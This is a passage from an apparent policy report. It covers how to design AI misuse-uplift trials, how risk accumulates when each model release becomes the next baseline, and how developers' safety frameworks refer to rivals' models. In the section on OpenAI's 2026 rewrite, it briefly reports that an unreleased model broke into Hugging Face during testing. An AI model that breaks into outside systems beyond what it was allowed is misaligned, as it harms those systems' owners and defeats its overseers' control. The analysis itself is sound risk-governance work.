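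An internet-only arm also needs few participants. Detecting the gap between a 20% success rate with search and 45% with the previous model takes about 50 people per arm, and fewer in the internet-only arm if the previous-model arm is much larger. A clear gain over search is only a rough check of the task, because a task that can detect a 25-point effect may still be too crude to detect a 5-point one.

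Careless work is especially dangerous in this kind of trial. The FDA explains that poor compliance, bad measurement and high dropout tend to shrink the difference between two treatments. In an ordinary trial, that can hide a real benefit and so hurt the sponsor, but in a non-inferiority trial it can produce a false pass in the sponsor's favor.

Participants who use the wrong model also make the two arms look more alike. EMA warns of a similar problem in drug trials, where patients on a weaker drug may take more additional medicine. In an AI trial, control participants who struggle with the old model have a similar reason to open the new one on their phones. Suppose the new model adds 5 points, so a trial with a 5-point margin and 1,220 people per arm should pass it only 5% of the time. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses the new model, the gap between the arms shrinks to 4 points,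 and the chance of a false pass rises to about one in eight.

Researchers often count dropouts as failures, which is cautious when they are trying to show that a tool helps. In a misuse trial, it can make a model look safer than it is, which favours the developer. If 16% of each arm drops out, success rates of 50% and 45% among those who finish become 42% and about 38%, and the gap falls from 5 points to 4.2. Evaluators should therefore also report results under other assumptions about what the dropouts would have achieved.

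### When the comparator no longer performs as it did

Without an internet-only arm, evaluators have to rely on older trials to estimate how much the comparator helps. This requires what drug regulators call the constancy assumption, that an existing treatment has about the same effect now as it had in the earlier trials. The FDA says the assumption can fail when patients, dosage, other treatments or ways of measuring outcomes have changed.

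Suppose an earlier trial found that the old model raised success by 25 points over search, and a new trial with no search arm shows that the new model adds less than 5 points to the old one. The evaluators conclude that the new model adds less than 30 points over search. But if people have since learned to use chatbots better, and the old model now adds 35 points, the new one could add nearly 40. The evaluators' conclusion about total uplift would then be wrong, even though the new trial measured the gap between the models correctly.

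There are several reasons to doubt constancy in AI trials. A developer can change a closed model's safeguards or withdraw the version that the earlier trial used, and search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. Hong expects novices' ability to get help from LLMs to change as they become more familiar with the models. The time limit can also matter, as it seemed to for the internet-only groups in Anthropic's trials. An open-weight model stays available as a comparator, but evaluators can't keep the participants' skills or the internet the same, so an old uplift figure for that model may still be out of date.

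The FDA also says a non-inferiority design may not be justified when medical practice or methods have changed substantially since the earlier trials. By analogy, an evaluator who can't defend the constancy assumption should run a new internet-only arm or limit the conclusion to the difference between the two models.

### The Active Site trial

None of the published studies described here is a trial of this size with an AI control arm, but two trials with internet-only controls show the difficulties researchers would face. In the Active Site trial, four of the 77 participants in the LLM group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The approximate interval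 for the difference runs from 10 percentage points lower with LLMs to 7 points higher.

Hong had planned for a much clearer result. Simulations suggested that 18.8% would succeed with the internet and 40.4% with LLMs. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would give 90% power at a 5% one-sided error rate. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were harder than expected. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, to roughly 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling, to roughly 17%. By the formula above, a trial would need about 350 people per arm to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 90% power at the same error rate.

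The LLM group still did better at some easier stages. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing), 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The LLM group also finished that task about six days earlier on average, and it was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps across the tasks. So the trial could detect help with parts of the work, but there were too few end-to-end successes to tell a useless tool from a fairly useful one. A trial comparing two similar models on end-to-end success would have been even less informative.

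A developer can't turn such a result into proof of non-inferiority. EMA says that switching to a non-inferiority claim after a trial has begun is rarely acceptable, partly because nobody will have set a suitable margin beforehand. Hong did use a later statistical analysis of all five tasks to estimate that LLMs make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, and that an effect above about 2.6 times is improbable. The estimate is useful, but its upper limit is loose enough to include the hypothetical new model that raises success from 20% to 50%.

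Active Site went to considerable effort to keep the control group away from AI. It blocked LLMs on participants' devices and on the network, including the AI summaries in search engines. Participants could read forums but not post, and they couldn't use email or messaging apps. The two groups worked in separate spaces. Even so, four of the 76 people in the control group said in an exit survey that they had occasionally used AI. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions, though the survey would have missed anyone who didn't admit to using it.

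Active Site also gave the LLM group GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. That was reasonable for a study of how much current models in general help novices. In a trial comparing one named model with its predecessor, researchers who added another model partway through would be unable to tell which model had caused the result.

### The Scale AI study

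Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, tested novices on biology problems at a computer. The control group had the ordinary internet and no LLMs. They used Google's "Web" tab, which shows only links, to avoid its AI summaries. The treatment group had several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which became available halfway through.

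Of the 57 participants, ten without a science background alternated between having and not having LLMs on successive tasks. This design needs fewer people because each person serves as their own control, so differences in ability largely cancel out. But someone who learns a useful method from an LLM may use it on the next task, when they don't have one, which would make the two conditions look more alike. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked under only one condition and typically did a single task.

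After adjustment, LLMs raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. The headline figure of 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio, because its confidence interval is for an odds ratio and multiplying the odds at 5% accuracy by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. Reading it as a multiple of the success rate would imply an accuracy of 21%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with LLMs scored 28% and those without scored 5.1%, a larger gain than the adjusted average.

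On one of the eight sets of tasks, the LLM group did no better than the control group, scoring 53.4% against 58.2%. These tasks concerned the design of a virus, and Zhang and colleagues had given participants the published paper that described the method. They suspect that this removed the hardest part, finding the right source, and left people only to interpret it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. This may be an example of poor assay sensitivity, because someone who saw only these results could conclude that LLMs don't help novices with virology, even though the same models could help a great deal on other tasks.

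The researchers logged every use of LLMs on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. They thought cheating was unlikely on the written tasks, where most participants were staff who worked on site for hourly pay with no bonus for good answers. A trial that pays for success, perhaps to imitate a determined attacker, would need stricter monitoring.

### A checklist for a trial with an AI control arm

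1. Elicit both models equally well. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using LLMs before assigning them to groups, so the control group had it too. With two AI arms, participants would also need the same tools, time and usage limits. If the open-weight model needs setting up, researchers should decide beforehand whether they or the participants will do it.
2. Match the safeguards, or treat any difference in them as part of what the trial is testing. Active Site's models had their safety classifiers off, which suits a test of ability.
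3. Stop participants from using other AI tools. In an AI control arm, researchers can't simply block every chatbot, so they need to supply one approved route to the permitted model, block the rest and log use in both arms. They should also say how many people broke the rules and analyse the results with and without them.
4. Include a third arm with internet search only, and run it at the same time as the two model arms.
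5. Publish the raw rates, with the number of people who started, dropped out and succeeded in each arm. Readers can then work out the interval and test the result against a margin of their own.

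## How risk can grow when each release becomes the next baseline

If a developer compares each new model with its last one, risk can rise a long way even when the developer applies its release rule correctly every time. Each accepted model becomes the baseline for the next, so small increases can add up to a large one, a pattern called the ratchet problem.

### Eight releases under one rule

In this invented example, 20% of people succeed at a safe stand-in for a harmful task with internet search alone. A developer then releases eight models, each raising the success rate by 4 percentage points. Its rule allows a release if the increase over the baseline is no more than 5 points.

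| Release | Success rate | Increase over the last model | Increase over the fixed 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 4 points: pass | 4 points: pass |
| 2 | 28% | 4 points: pass | 8 points: fail |
| 3 | 32% | 4 points: pass | 12 points: fail |
| 4 | 36% | 4 points: pass | 16 points: fail |
| 5 | 40% | 4 points: pass | 20 points: fail |
| 6 | 44% | 4 points: pass | 24 points: fail |
| 7 | 48% | 4 points: pass | 28 points: fail |
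| 8 | 52% | 4 points: pass | 32 points: fail |

If the developer compares each model with the one before it, and the first with search, all eight models pass and the success rate reaches 52%. If it compares each model with the original 20%, the second model fails. With ten attempts a year, successes would rise from an average of 2 a year to 5.2. Each release adds only 0.4 a year, or one extra success every two and a half years.

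If success starts at *s*₀ and each release adds *g* points, success after *n* releases is *s*₀ + *n* × *g*. A developer that uses its last model as the baseline checks only whether *g* is within the limit, so the rule limits each step but not the total. With 5-point steps, eight releases would take success from 20% to 60%.

A developer can also make the steps smaller by releasing more often. A model that adds 12 points would fail, but three versions that add 4 points each would pass, and attackers would end up with the same help. Eight releases might take one company several years, but the industry as a whole releases models faster.

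If the developer states its limit as a ratio, the permitted increase can grow with each release. Suppose each model may raise the success rate by up to 10% of its predecessor's, and each uses the full allowance. Starting from 20%, the first increase is 2 percentage points, and the eighth, which takes the rate to about 43%, is almost 4. Raman and colleagues warned that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk from AI, and a ratio rule is one way that could happen. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

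Small trials make the cumulative increase harder to detect. If the developer runs a separate trial for each of the eight releases, with 36 people using the new model and 36 using the previous one, each trial has only a 5% to 6% chance of finding a statistically significant increase, by the usual approximation. There is about a 64% chance that none of the eight trials finds one. A single trial of the same size comparing the eighth model with internet search would have about an 85% chance of detecting the 32-point increase.

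### When the baseline is an open-weight model

Risk can also keep rising when the baseline is another developer's model. Suppose success with the best closed model rises by *r* points a month, and the best open-weight model reaches the same level *L* months later. The gap between them is then roughly *r* × *L*. The table, again using invented numbers, shows the position after two years if success with the closed model starts at 20% and rises by 1 point a month, with a limit of 5 points.

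| Lag | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 32% | 44% | 12 points | Fail |
| 6 months | 38% | 44% | 6 points | Fail |
| 4 months | 40% | 44% | 4 points | Pass |
| 2 months | 42% | 44% | 2 points | Pass |

The closed model passes in the two cases where open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, give the most help. It would pass as easily at 84% as at 44% if the lag and the rate of progress stayed the same. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months in general ability and six or seven in cybersecurity, so the same closed model could pass in one field and fail in the other.

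The result also depends on the speed of progress. At 2 points a month, a four-month lag produces an 8-point gap and the closed model fails. If progress then slowed to 1 point a month, a later closed model would pass, although it would be more dangerous than the one that failed.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives a reason to expect the gap to persist while both levels rise. Training an image classifier to a particular accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Such savings let more people train a model of a given quality (the access effect) and let everyone train a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest spenders can therefore keep their lead while smaller developers reach levels that were recently at the frontier. The paper's model is conceptual and assumes that each group's spending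 stays constant, so it doesn't predict the size of the gap.

A developer that publishes an open-weight model also raises the baseline for its own next closed model. Two developers can also raise each other's baselines. Suppose the best closed model gives a 40% success rate and each developer may exceed the other's best model by 5 points. The open-weight developer can release a model at 45%, the closed developer can follow at 50%, and the open-weight developer can then go to 55%. The success rate has risen 15 points, although no release exceeded the other developer's best model by more than 5. Raman and colleagues reject the equivalent rule for open weights, in which a developer judges each open release against its previous one, calling it a slippery slope and bad risk management.

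### Risk creep

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described this problem as "risk creep". Several models may each add too little risk to cross a threshold for new risk, but together produce a large increase. The Forum's members at the time included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which had published safety frameworks.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers move to post-AI baselines, each model may appear incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues worry that companies could each weaken their safeguards a little, and that the total increase in risk could go unnoticed unless a regulator or some other body monitors it.

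Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers' inconsistent choice of baselines makes the problem worse. They warn that the lack of a shared baseline, combined with comparisons against competitors, may hide a rise in total risk and create a false sense of safety. They list as an open problem how to measure risk so that results stay comparable and reflect accumulation across all developers. They classify this as a failure of implementation, meaning that people apparently agree on the principle but don't put it into practice.

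The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of greater openness by what a release adds to existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that small increases in risk over successive releases can add up to a substantial total. Evaluators who compare each release with existing alternatives can miss this growth if nobody tracks the total.

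These are mostly warnings about what could happen. To measure how much risk builds up across releases, evaluators would have to test a long series of models against the same comparison group. Anthropic's published trials can't be used for this because the company changed the tasks, time limits and thresholds between models.

### The earlier models are already out

Defenders of post-AI baselines can reply that the baseline rises because people really can do more with the models already available. If the seventh model in the example is open-weight, people can reach 48% success whether or not the developer releases the eighth. Withholding the eighth would then prevent an increase of only 4 points. Attributing all 32 points to the eighth release would hold its developer responsible for the increases from earlier releases, some of which may have come from other companies.

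According to the Frontier Model Forum, a fixed baseline could handicap a developer that keeps to 2023 standards if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum also says that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a past year's conditions may no longer match those an attacker would face.

The reply is right about what a release adds, but it doesn't settle how much total risk is tolerable. An evaluator needs the current baseline to measure the added risk and a fixed reference to judge the total, and the two results can call for different actions.

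| | Total risk is tolerable | Total risk is too high |
|---|---|---|
| The release adds little | The release is acceptable on both counts | Refusing it prevents little, so someone must reduce the total by other means |
| The release adds a lot | The decision depends on whether the release would make the total intolerable | Refusing it prevents a further large increase |

A ratchet leads to the top-right cell. A developer measuring only added risk can't tell that cell from the one to its left, because the developer's test gives the same result in both.

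The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects to adopting marginal risk as a standard concept because people use it to justify taking unacceptable risks. The table supports part of that objection, since a small added risk doesn't make the total acceptable. But if evaluators dropped the concept, they would lose the information in the table's rows, which they need to judge whether refusing a release would help.

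The reply can also understate the effect of withholding a model. Suppose the developer withholds its fifth model, so that the best available model still gives 36% success. The sixth model would give 44%, which is now 8 points above the baseline, so it fails as well, as does every later model. Publishing the fifth model therefore adds 4 points and also makes the sixth acceptable. If a rival releases a comparable model, however, the baseline rises to 40% anyway, and withholding the fifth model has only delayed the increase.

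Baselines could rise faster if companies included the risk from models they expect competitors to build. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers this possibility. Each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to do so. For example, a developer could cite a 50% baseline when the best available model gave only 40%, and its own release would help make the forecast come true.

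### How the total can come down

The reply is strongest for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes their release as one-directional. A developer that uses its own closed predecessor as the baseline, however, treats that model's availability as permanent, though it could withdraw the model. Suppose its current closed model gives 48% success, the best open-weight model gives 44%, and the company is considering a new model that gives 52%. The new model adds 4 points to the current situation, but withdrawing the old model would reduce success to 44%. Compared with that 44%, the new model adds 8 points, which would fail the 5-point rule.

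Withdrawing closed models can't reduce risk by more than the gap between closed and open models, which is roughly *r* × *L*. In this example, open-weight models improve by 1 point a month, so the 4-point benefit would disappear after four months. Withdrawal could still be worthwhile if an attack were likely in that period, or if defenders could use the time.

Better defences can reduce the total even when nobody can withdraw a model. If new defences stopped half the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the 52% in the example would fall to 26%. To bring it back to the original 20%, they would have to stop about 62%. Pilz and colleagues think the companies with the most computing power can help, because they usually have the best models first. They could offer security tools that detect and respond to attacks that use weaker models, and could run more copies than an attacker can afford.

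That advantage may be worth less in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable model for predicting protein structures may not make it easy to find cures for toxic agents developed with a slightly weaker one. Some uses of AI may inherently favour attackers, so evaluators can't assume that defences will keep pace.

A shorter lag between closed and open-weight models makes a closed model look less dangerous when the two are compared, which helps it pass release tests. It also gives defenders less time to prepare before anyone can download an equivalent model.

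Uplift trials measure whether people complete a laboratory or computer task, so their results may not reflect improvements in defence, such as a country buying more vaccines or companies improving their screening of DNA orders. Tse and colleagues list four dimensions for estimating the likelihood and severity of harm: societal resilience, the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the model's enabling capability. An estimate of total risk would need all four, so a rising success rate in a trial isn't an exact measure of rising risk.

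### Drugs, medical devices and trains

Non-inferiority trials for drugs have a similar weakness, which statisticians call biocreep. A regulator can approve a drug that is slightly worse than the existing treatment, and another company can then test its own drug against that one. Suppose a placebo helps 30% of patients, the established drug helps 60%, and a new drug is allowed to be up to 10 points worse than the one it is tested against. If three successive drugs were each almost 10 points worse than the last, the third would help just over 30% of patients, hardly more than a placebo, even though each was tested against an approved drug.

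The FDA's guidance reduces this danger by basing the margin on the comparator's own effect over placebo. The allowed loss therefore shrinks as the comparator gets weaker, but the total decline can still be large. If each new drug must keep at least half of its comparator's advantage, a 30-point advantage can fall to 15 points, then 7.5, then 3.75. A 5-point rule for AI misuse has no such adjustment, because a developer may add 5 points whether the baseline success rate is 20% or 50%. Regulators could prevent the drift in drugs altogether by requiring comparison with the best established treatment. The equivalent protection in misuse trials is to keep comparing models with internet search.

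Medical devices in the United States can form longer chains of comparisons. Makers of many moderate-risk devices can get clearance by showing that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, usually without a new clinical trial. The older device may have been cleared the same way, so the comparisons can lead back to products sold before the 1976 law that created this process. Each device may closely resemble the one before it even if the newest is very different from the original. The analogy is weaker when something goes wrong, because a manufacturer can recall a faulty device and stop selling it, but a developer can't recall an open-weight model.

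GAMAB, the French transport principle, also uses existing systems as the baseline, but it allows no increase in risk, so risk can't build up from one system to the next. If a safer system enters service, it can become the standard for the next one, so the baseline can only become safer. The first AI release in the example would fail under a rule that allowed no increase, because it raises success from 20% to 24%.

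A rail operator often replaces an old system with a new one, so the new system's risk replaces the old one's. AI models, especially open-weight ones, tend to accumulate instead, and people can use several together. Total risk could therefore rise even if each new model had to be no more helpful to attackers than the last.

Other industries set risk limits that don't depend on the previous product. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An aircraft maker can't justify exceeding such a limit by showing that its last aircraft was nearly as dangerous. AI developers lack comparable records of failures, so they usually set capability thresholds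 instead. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this approach often neglects outside factors, such as who might attack.

### Keeping the baseline fixed

The most direct remedy is to keep using the same reference point, such as the tools of 2023. The Frontier Model Forum reported in June 2025 that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk before safeguards. In the eight-release example, such a baseline would have revealed the problem at the second model.

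Evaluators can also use historical evidence to set a fixed baseline. Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without LLMs from past attack frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and have experts review the results. They then estimate how much risk LLMs add. This baseline is suitable for tracking the total increase in risk because new releases don't change it. But if analysts update the frequencies with recent incidents, some of those incidents will involve AI, and unless analysts separate them out, the supposedly AI-free baseline will rise too.

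A fixed baseline can become less useful for choosing between releases. Once the second model has failed, every later one fails too, whether it adds 1 point or 15. Developers would then have a reason to reset the baseline, and increases would start accumulating again from the higher level. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers could sustain a fixed standard without rules shared across the industry or between countries.

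Keeping the baseline fixed also won't help if a developer relaxes the threshold. Anthropic relaxed its critical-failure threshold between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which allowed a more helpful model to pass, just as raising the baseline would have.

### Limiting the total increase

A cumulative limit caps the total increase since a fixed starting point, and each release still has its own limit. Suppose the developer may add at most 5 points per release and 15 in total. In the example, the first three releases meet both limits and success reaches 32%. The fourth would raise it to 36%, one point over the total limit, so that release fails.

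Companies can apply the limit without working out who caused each part of the increase. If every developer kept its own models below 35% success on the same test, an attacker who used only one model would also stay below 35%. Giving each company a 15-point allowance on top of what its rivals had added would be much weaker, because the allowances could add up. Evaluators would still need to test models together, since two models that each stay below the limit might exceed it in combination.

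Developers also need time to act before they reach the limit. If building stronger safeguards takes as long as two releases, and each release adds 4 points, a developer with a 35% limit has to start building them by the time success reaches 27%. Tse and colleagues use a similar two-level system, with "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings that call for stronger measures. They recommend more cautious thresholds for open-weight models, because developers lose most of their control after release. Raman and colleagues suggest that developers of open-weight models might set a threshold halfway to human expert performance instead of waiting until a model reaches it.

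A fixed baseline makes large accumulated risks easy to detect, but confirming that a model is just under the limit can require a large trial. Raman and colleagues suggest checking whether the upper end of the confidence interval is below the threshold, and recommend a larger sample if the interval includes the threshold. For the first model in the example, 4 points above search, about 175 people per arm would give an 80% chance of ruling out a 15-point increase at a 5% one-sided error rate. For the third, 12 points above search, the same test would need about 2,600 per arm. Developers who can't run such a trial could treat a result close to the limit as a failure.

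### Reporting both baselines

A developer can report both comparisons without first agreeing on how much total risk is tolerable. In the example, it would report that the eighth model raises success by 4 points over the previous model and by 32 points over internet search. Readers need both figures because the first leaves out the accumulated increase, and the second alone might lead them to think that withholding this release would prevent all of it.

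*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The extra comparison adds fairly little to a study's cost, since an internet-only arm can be small when AI gives a large advantage. The figures would be most useful if companies used the same task and fixed reference, so that outsiders could track total risk across developers.

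The Frontier Model Forum proposes that developers commit to standards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This could stop one company's safeguards from falling behind those of its peers, but it wouldn't detect a gradual decline across the whole industry, because the norm would decline too. To detect that, developers would also need to publish results against the fixed reference.

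Reporting both baselines takes little enough work that developers could begin before they settle the other questions. It can show that risk is growing from release to release, but only a limit on total risk can stop that growth. Such a limit needs a fixed reference point, someone who can enforce it against every developer, and a judgement about how much possible harm is acceptable in exchange for AI's benefits. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers can be open about their own thresholds, but that the final judgement requires public debate and institutions that represent more than the companies.

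## Company rules that depend on rivals' models

AI companies decide what protections a model needs under their own safety frameworks, and other companies' models can affect that decision in two ways. A company may compare its model with what is already available when deciding whether the model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Or it may accept that the model is dangerous but still relax the safeguards because a rival has a similar model without them. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

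### Thresholds defined by comparison

Meta published its framework in February 2025. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

Taken literally, this definition is very hard to meet once two companies have similar models. If Meta and another company each have a model that gives a small group enough help to cause a catastrophe, the group could use either one, so removing only one would not prevent the catastrophe. Neither model is therefore critical, just as none of the five asbestos mines counts as a cause under a but-for test. The first company to reach a dangerous level of ability would have a critical model only until a second company caught up. Williams and colleagues think it is unclear how Meta applies the definition, so Meta may not read it this strictly.

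Microsoft's framework, from the same month, is less absolute. After testing a model, Microsoft assesses more broadly whether it has a dangerous capability and at what level. This includes the model's uplift over currently available tools, including open-weight models, so each new open-weight release can reduce the uplift Microsoft attributes to its next model. Amazon sets its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks at material uplift over publicly available research or existing tools. Its only example of a tool is internet search, so it is unclear whether other companies' models count.

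OpenAI and Anthropic instead tie some of their thresholds to a past year. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the baseline for High capability in biology is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise (for example, with access only to the best AI models of 2023) require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

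| Framework | What the company compares the model with | Can a rival's release change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model | Yes |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools, including open-weight models | Yes |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools | Unclear |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (biology) | The tools of 2021 | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026 (novel weapons) | The best AI models of 2023 | No |

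In the four-arm example used earlier, the success rate with the new model is 30 points higher than with internet search but only 10 points higher than with the best open-weight model. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a gain of 15 points, and search stands in for the tools of 2021. The new model would cross the threshold under OpenAI's comparison but not if the baseline were the best open-weight model.

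A company whose threshold moves in this way never has to lower a safeguard. It finds that its model has not crossed the threshold, applies its ordinary protections and has nothing to announce. Relaxing safeguards on a model that has already crossed a fixed threshold is more visible, and OpenAI has written the most detailed conditions for doing so.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had no provision for comparing risk with competitors' models. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had also said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under the April 2025 version, it can release a model rated High once its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Section 4.3 of the new version,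 "Marginal risk", covers what OpenAI may do if a rival is less careful.

The section applies when another frontier developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability, OpenAI's two levels of danger, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. The capability must be in one of the three areas OpenAI tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, so a forecast would not be enough, but the framework doesn't specify what evidence would be. OpenAI may adjust its requirements only in the area concerned, so a rival's unprotected hacking model would not justify relaxing protections in biology.

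OpenAI must then meet three further conditions. First, it must assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is a marginal-risk test that includes the rival's model in the baseline, and OpenAI does the assessment itself. The framework gives no figure for a meaningful increase. If weaker safeguards raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1.0% to 1.1%, expected deaths would rise by ten a year, and careful readers of the framework could disagree about whether that increase is meaningful.

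The same condition should stop OpenAI from citing a rival's much weaker model. As the section is worded, a rival's High system could trigger it even if OpenAI's own model is Critical. But attackers who could get only High capability elsewhere would gain a great deal from a poorly protected Critical model, so OpenAI could hardly claim that overall risk had stayed the same.

OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment. It does not promise to name the rival, publish its assessment or give notice before the change takes effect.

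The last condition is that OpenAI keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to validate that claim. The framework doesn't specify who would receive the information or how much more protective the safeguards must be. The condition could be demanding if the rival's model is closed and has moderate safeguards. It requires very little if the model is open-weight, because anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and almost any filter on OpenAI's servers would be more protective than none.

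Rivals' models can also influence OpenAI's decisions outside section 4.3. Under section 4.2, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards on a High or Critical model are sufficient. It considers the model's ability, the threat, how well the safeguards work, and the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. To assess that baseline risk, the group reviews any non-OpenAI models that have crossed the thresholds, along with "any public evidence" of their safeguards.

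That is a much lower standard of evidence than rigorous confirmation, and section 4.2 doesn't oblige OpenAI to announce the comparison or to stay ahead of the rival. The group could find a set of safeguards sufficient partly because the risk from other companies was already high. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployment decisions, but it may summarise or redact them, so outsiders might not learn how much the comparison influenced a decision. The group only makes recommendations, while OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and a board committee oversees it.

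### The rewrite OpenAI announced in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It contains no provision for relaxing safeguards because of a rival, and it commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. If OpenAI used section 4.3 of the older document, the weakened safeguards would presumably still have to meet this commitment. The new document did not replace the older one, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

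On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Both events concern OpenAI's own models, so they give little indication of whether the company will keep the clause on rivals. OpenAI still used the existing framework on 1 September to designate Astra its first Critical model. At the beginning of December 2026, the April 2025 version still appeared to be the latest published.

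### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2026

Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. It would do so only in consultation with government authorities.

In October 2024 Anthropic introduced a much broader provision, which it kept in the May 2025 version. It covered any developer that passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It did not require a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe. In return for the greater freedom, Anthropic made the promise described earlier, to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to reduce it.

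The provision was looser than OpenAI's in two ways. Anthropic could use it when a rival was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, whereas OpenAI must confirm that the rival has already passed one. Anthropic also did not promise to stay more protective than the rival.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In the new policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which the overall risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation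 "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic therefore divided its policy into two parts. The first contains the plans that it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. The second contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. At the threshold for novel weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures to a wider set of uses. It recommends that the industry meet a higher standard, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past a model's safeguards reliably or to misuse stolen weights.

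The new wording reverses how the policy depends on rivals. In 2024 and 2025, strict safeguards were the default, and a careless rival was a reason to relax them. Now Anthropic's own plan is the default, and the company has added "competitor-contingent commitments" meant to keep it in line with the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. In that case, the old wording required it to keep the strict safeguards, while the new wording allows it to do less than it recommends.

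For less advanced threats, the new policy may be firmer than the old one. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and lists this among the plans that don't depend on other companies. The 2025 provision would have let it lower those protections if a rival lacked them. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) also clarified that it can pause development whenever it thinks it should, even if the policy doesn't require it to.

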